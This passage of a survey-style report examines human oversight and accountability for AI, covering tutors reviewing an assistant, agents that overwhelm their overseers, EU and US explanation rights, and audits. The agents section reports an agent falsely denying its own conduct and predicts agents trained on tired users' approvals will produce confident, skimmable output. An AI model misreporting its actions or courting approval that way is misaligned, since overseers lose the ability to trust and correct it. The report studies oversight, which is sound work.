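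After these changes, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. Although they had praised the sharing feature, all but one rated the work as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact made the tutors notice how little they had. The ratings are only a rough guide because they come from eight people who used the new screens for about three weeks. The researchers also studied what the work was like and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

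The tutors had no agreed standard for what the assistant was supposed to do, and the interface could not provide one. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Without a standard to judge the assistant's answers by, a better explanation of those answers would not have helped. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team, or whoever else is responsible, has to choose the standard, or the choice will fall to whichever tutor reads the conversation.

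### Oversight as a matter of relationships

The tutors had been sharing odd conversations in private chats before the researchers gave them a page for it, much as the hotline staff discussed puzzling scores with whoever sat nearby. The opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that such contacts are central to oversight, and that oversight also depends on how a system's users deal with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. Laws and research tend to treat oversight as something that happens between one person and one system. AI could weaken contact between colleagues, because someone who has a confident-looking score may see less reason to ask a colleague.

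Banks presents no new data, but the field studies offer some support. At Duke, nurses helped design the system and could raise problems with people who had the power to change it. The hotline staff had a comment box, but many felt nobody was listening. The tutors wanted more contact with students, partly to find out whether their work did any good.

Relationships do not guarantee good judgement, however. Hotline staff learned about the tool from each other and came to share some false beliefs about it. Faas and colleagues point out that more contact can also conflict with privacy, because a tutor who gets to know the students is also reading their conversations with the assistant.

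### Whether agents wear down their overseers

AI agents make oversight harder because they can edit files, run programs and send data over many steps with little supervision. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the usual way of building and using agents damages the skills that oversight requires.

Their argument starts from the overseer's workload. A person using an agent has to get a job done while checking the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the risks of each step. The agent produces all this faster than anyone can read it and repeatedly requires permission to continue. After enough requests, people approve them without much thought. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the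 more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce agents that write more of it, and users will have even less reason to look closely. The prediction is plausible, and similar training has already produced chatbots that flatter their users, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened with agents.

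Interviews with software developers support the claim about shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that the experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some felt distant from code they were supposed to review. However, interviews held at one time cannot show that anyone's skills have declined. A shortcut may also be sensible if the developer has already restricted what the agent can access.

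There is less evidence for the stronger claim that overseeing a system gradually harms the people who do it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who use AI for other tasks, such as an early finding that brain connectivity was lower when people wrote essays with a language model. Faas and colleagues cite a study closer to oversight, a year-long study of radiation oncology by Ehsan and colleagues, which mainly discusses harm to staff's mastery and autonomy. But the lung specialists in Lebovitz's study still examined the tool's results carefully several years after their department had bought it.

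The evidence from the hotline is mixed. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the tool less often, partly because they were used to it and partly because they no longer expected anyone to act on their feedback. Managers could address the second cause without changing the tool. By then, at least four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had asked whether such screeners would be as good at catching wrong scores as those who had worked without the tool, but none of these studies compared the two groups.

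Agents remove several things that helped people catch errors in other settings. A call screener had heard the caller, but a developer may never have read the code an agent wrote. Someone reviewing an agent's work may also face hundreds of steps with nothing marking the one that matters, whereas a radiologist could study one marked spot.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Software could group related actions for review together and require explicit approval only for risky steps. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work unaided, and stop rewarding them for the volume they approve. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. This would directly measure how well overseers catch errors, which most of these field studies did not do, though staff might reasonably resent it as surveillance.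 The proposals come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who oversee agents.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would not be enough, since tired people seldom read them closely and the explanations may be wrong. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied its own conduct, so overseers need independent records as well as the system's own account. An auditor can compare an agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did, even if the person who approved the work was not paying attention.

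## What laws, court rulings and audits show about accountability

An auditor may discover what happened by comparing an agent's summary with its log, but this alone does not hold anyone accountable. Under Bovens's definition, accountability also requires someone who can question those responsible, judge their conduct and impose consequences. Laws on automated decisions provide some of these elements, but seldom all.

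### Whether European data protection law gives a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, put their own case and demand that a human intervene. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

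None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71 does, and it is part of the regulation's introduction, which helps courts interpret the rules but is not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017, *International Data Privacy Law*) concluded that people had no right to such an explanation, because lawmakers had left it out of the binding text. When an organisation must inform people as it collects their data, it has not yet made a decision, so it can describe its system only in general terms.

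Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. A general description of credit scoring would not meet that standard for someone refused a loan.

### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union through a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, CK's credit score was good. CK complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court later found that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic of the check. The city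 of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this decision, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to give CK.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

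The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Russell soon after denying that the right existed. A counterfactual alone would not have helped the loan applicant with the repaid debt, because it assumes the record is correct. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, which would let the applicant find the mistake.

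The words "actually applied" also rule out giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The Court did not choose a method for testing whether a reason played a part, and the proofs about feature attribution suggest that choosing one would be hard. A bank that sends applicants the output of a standard explanation program may therefore not know whether it has complied.

Companies often refuse to explain their scores, claiming that the method is a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes that the case also concerned Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which normally denied people access when it would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled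 out such a blanket exclusion. The applicant may still not see the formula, even though it is disclosed to an official who can question the company.

The right covers only solely automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve each score. The Court had partly closed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule still does not cover a bank whose staff seriously consider other evidence, even if the score influences them.

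### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of those remaining cases. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the loan case, the provider would be a software company and the deployer would be the bank.

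Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate, what changes are planned, what oversight measures are in place and, where relevant, how to store and interpret logs. In interviews, overseers asked for much of this information. But the instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the Act does not require providers to include a particular explanation method.

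Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A provider could therefore build good controls, warn overseers about overreliance and still sell a system whose mistakes most overseers miss.

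The deployer has to choose those people, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's copy of the text). This list covers most of the conditions for effective oversight that an explanation cannot supply.

*Article 86* gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

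In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council, attributes the postponement to unfinished technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

| Rule | Who owes what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation explains a solely automated decision to the person | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider informs the deployer and makes oversight possible | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
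| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer assigns capable people to oversight | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains its decision to the person | 2 August 2026, but with a complication |

Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it applies from the Act's general starting date. However, the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to, and a court may have to decide.

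The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless someone later changes their design significantly. A private bank could therefore keep using an old, largely unchanged scoring program indefinitely. If such systems are meant for public authorities, however, providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

The delay may not solve the practical problems. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy research organisation FPF, reports that several countries had yet to appoint supervisory authorities. It also notes that employers no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI sufficiently, only to support them in learning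 about it.

Providers may also lack the information they are supposed to pass on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions for a hypothetical hiring tool. The tool would use another company's language model to read applications and score candidates. Its provider would be legally responsible for the whole system but might not learn enough about the model to show compliance. In that case, the people overseeing the tool for the employer would know even less.

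The 2026 changes do strengthen supervision in one area. The Commission's AI Office will be solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to provide access to a system, explain the system and preserve records, and it can enter the company's premises and question staff. If a company refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. This comes close to Bovens's full accountability relation, because officials can ask follow-up questions and punish a bad answer.

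### Taking part in a decision and being able to stop it

The GDPR and the AI Act rely on different kinds of human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if it runs anyway but they can change or prevent the result.

Suppose a bank sends a refusal letter only after a loan officer signs it. A busy officer may sign 200 letters a day without reading the files. If the letters instead go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, the officer can spend the afternoon on the ten most doubtful cases. But if the officer is off sick, all 200 letters go out without review.

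Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a gate, because a decision that requires a human step is not solely automated. European data protection authorities add that this step must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires what Baum and Laux describe as a switch, operated by someone who is prepared and able to use it. A bank could comply with either article but not the other. An officer who must approve each refusal may have no way of noticing that the program has started to fail, and a specialist who monitors the program's error rates may take no part in individual decisions.

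Baum and Laux add that an overseer who reviews decisions only after they take effect can improve later ones but is too late to prevent harm already done. The tutors who read a chatbot's conversations days later were in this position. Another option is to set limits before the system runs, such as forbidding automatic refusals of loans above a certain amount. This may suit AI agents, which often act too fast for anyone to intervene.

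The same person often has to approve decisions and judge whether the approvals are any good, and Baum and Laux treat this as a problem that designers must address. An officer who has approved a refusal is poorly placed to judge a set of approvals that includes their own.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. If a lender breaks these rules, applicants can sue for any losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

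The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without stating that the period was too short or why a short residence suggests that someone will not repay. The letter may help an applicant spot a false record, but it does not justify the lender's rule, just as MYCIN did not justify its rule about tetracycline.

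In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, warned lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit even when they use complex algorithms. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025. But that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons without the circulars, though they would have less advice about complex models.

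### Documents, logs and audits

Several kinds of document and inspection are meant to help regulators and auditors judge a system as a whole.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting datasets with datasheets, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics. The people who assembled the data answer questions about why they collected it, who and what it covers, how they obtained and cleaned it, what it should not be used for, and who maintains it. A datasheet might show that a lender's training data came only from salaried applicants, which an explanation of a single refusal would not show.

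*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, recommends a short document for each trained model, called a model card, that covers the model's intended uses, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups. The breakdown by group is the most useful part for an overseer, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 70% for people over 65.

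In an impact assessment, an organisation considers the harms a system could cause before using it. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire about a planned automated decision system, including the data it uses and the people it affects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can challenge them, but each department assesses its own project and has an interest in a low score.

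Logs record what a system did and when. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to generate logs automatically and deployers to keep them for at least six months. A log can settle a dispute about what happened if the system recorded the relevant events and neither the system nor its operator could alter the record.

In an audit, someone examines a system against a standard. Auditors with full access can inspect code, data and records, while those outside the organisation can often only send the system test cases and compare its answers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of some software that employers use to select job applicants or employees for promotion. An independent auditor calculates how often the software favours people in each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity:

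impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

If software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of an audit from the past year and tell candidates that it uses the software. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report 0.75 and keep using the software unchanged. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks the people who would do the job best.

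### Whether organisations use them

New York's law had little visible effect in its first months of enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and the city's definition is narrow. It covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide whether their software meets this definition, and need not tell anyone if they conclude that it does not. Wright and colleagues therefore could not tell which employers were breaking the law and which were exempt. Applicants could not tell either,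 which is a serious flaw in a law meant to hold employers to account. An employer with a bad audit result would also have an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply.

The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the city agency responsible for enforcing the law mostly waited for complaints, and had received only two in about two years. The agency also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know exists, so enforcement depended on notices that most employers had not posted.

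Voluntary documents have spread further, but many are incomplete. For *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the platform's models had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers often described how they had trained a model but seldom filled in the sections on its limitations and evaluation, which overseers most need. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose moderately. People therefore seem to notice the cards, but the increase doesn't show that they used the models more carefully.

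The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, so the fall may not be due only to growing secrecy. The index also does not show whether anyone acted on the information that companies disclosed.

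### Seeing a system without power over it

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that people who can see how a system works can also hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and repeated disclosures without consequences may make people cynical. Another is that an organisation can publish so much that readers cannot find what matters. A 40-page privacy policy gives users full information and leaves them to protect themselves, although their only real choice is to accept it or go without the service.

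Even experts may not be able to tell how a program behaves from its published code, and a description of the program goes out of date when the developer updates the program. Ananny and Crawford also object to the idea of looking inside a system, because an algorithm's effects depend on the people and institutions around it. To understand a child-welfare score, for example, an investigator would have to look at how the program calculates it and how managers treat staff who override it. Ananny and Crawford recommend holding the people and institutions to account along with the algorithm.

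This is a good argument against treating disclosure as sufficient, and New York's hiring law illustrates it well. It is less convincing as practical guidance, because a court needs a particular organisation to give orders to, and claiming that responsibility lies with a whole arrangement of people and machines could help each of those people avoid it.

### Blaming people who could not prevent the error

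Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and identifies two problems. Most evidence suggests that people are poor at overseeing algorithms, because they follow wrong advice and override correct advice. Yet the policies make governments more comfortable using flawed algorithms, since a human is supposed to catch the errors.

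When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision. The managers who bought the program and the company that sold it chose its data and set the caseworker's targets, but they appear less responsible than the person whose name is on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

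Suppose the bank's program makes 50 errors a month and the loan officer, who has 20 seconds per file, catches five. On paper, the officer was competent and had the authority to reverse all 50, so the bank can describe the other 45 as failures of oversight. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) makes the related complaint that the AI Act requires a person with the competence, training and authority for this job, but nobody says exactly who that person is or how to do the job. McClune adds that many companies give it to an existing employee.

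Before the agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and could refuse permission. If the bank had to do this, a trial with planted errors would reveal the figure of five in 50 before any applicant was harmed. The AI Act does not require this much, but a regulator could ask for such a trial as evidence that oversight is effective.

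Green's account of human weakness is probably too general. Hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and the social workers in the randomised trial used a score to protect children better. Those workers had information that the program lacked and time to discuss it. This supports Green's proposal more than it contradicts it, because only a test in the workplace can show whether staff have those advantages. Removing the human would not necessarily assign blame correctly, either. An applicant refused by a fully automatic program may find that nobody at the bank will take responsibility for the decision.

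### What disclosure allows others to do

Defenders of transparency can reply that information need not be useful to everyone. Most people never read a company's accounts, but they benefit if an analyst reads them and discovers fraud. The same may be true of AI systems if a few journalists, researchers and lawyers have the access and skill to examine them.

Audits of facial analysis software provide some of the best evidence on accountability. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, and their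 error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5% respectively. The comparison suggests that being named publicly pushed companies to improve, although it was not an experiment. The researchers needed only the ability to run the software on photographs they had chosen and a public that cared about the result. They had no explanation of how the products worked and no legal power over the companies.

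Journalists had much fuller access in Rotterdam, where the city had used a program to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city gave the program and its training data to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. They changed one characteristic at a time to show readers how it affected the score. The city had already stopped using the program in 2021, partly because an outside review had criticised it.

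Courts can act even when a government discloses too little. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government had not revealed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system worked. The court gave this as one reason the law violated the right to private life. The judges did not need an explanation of any individual score, because the government had to justify the system and could not do so while keeping the model secret.

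An individual explanation can also start this process. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the Austrian social ministry's website, says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must therefore be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. CK's case supports this, since the demand for an explanation of one refused phone contract led to a ruling that binds credit agencies throughout the EU. But the case took years of litigation, which few people would undertake over a contract worth 10 euros a month. A regulator that can demand the same information for every refusal does not have to wait for an individual to sue.
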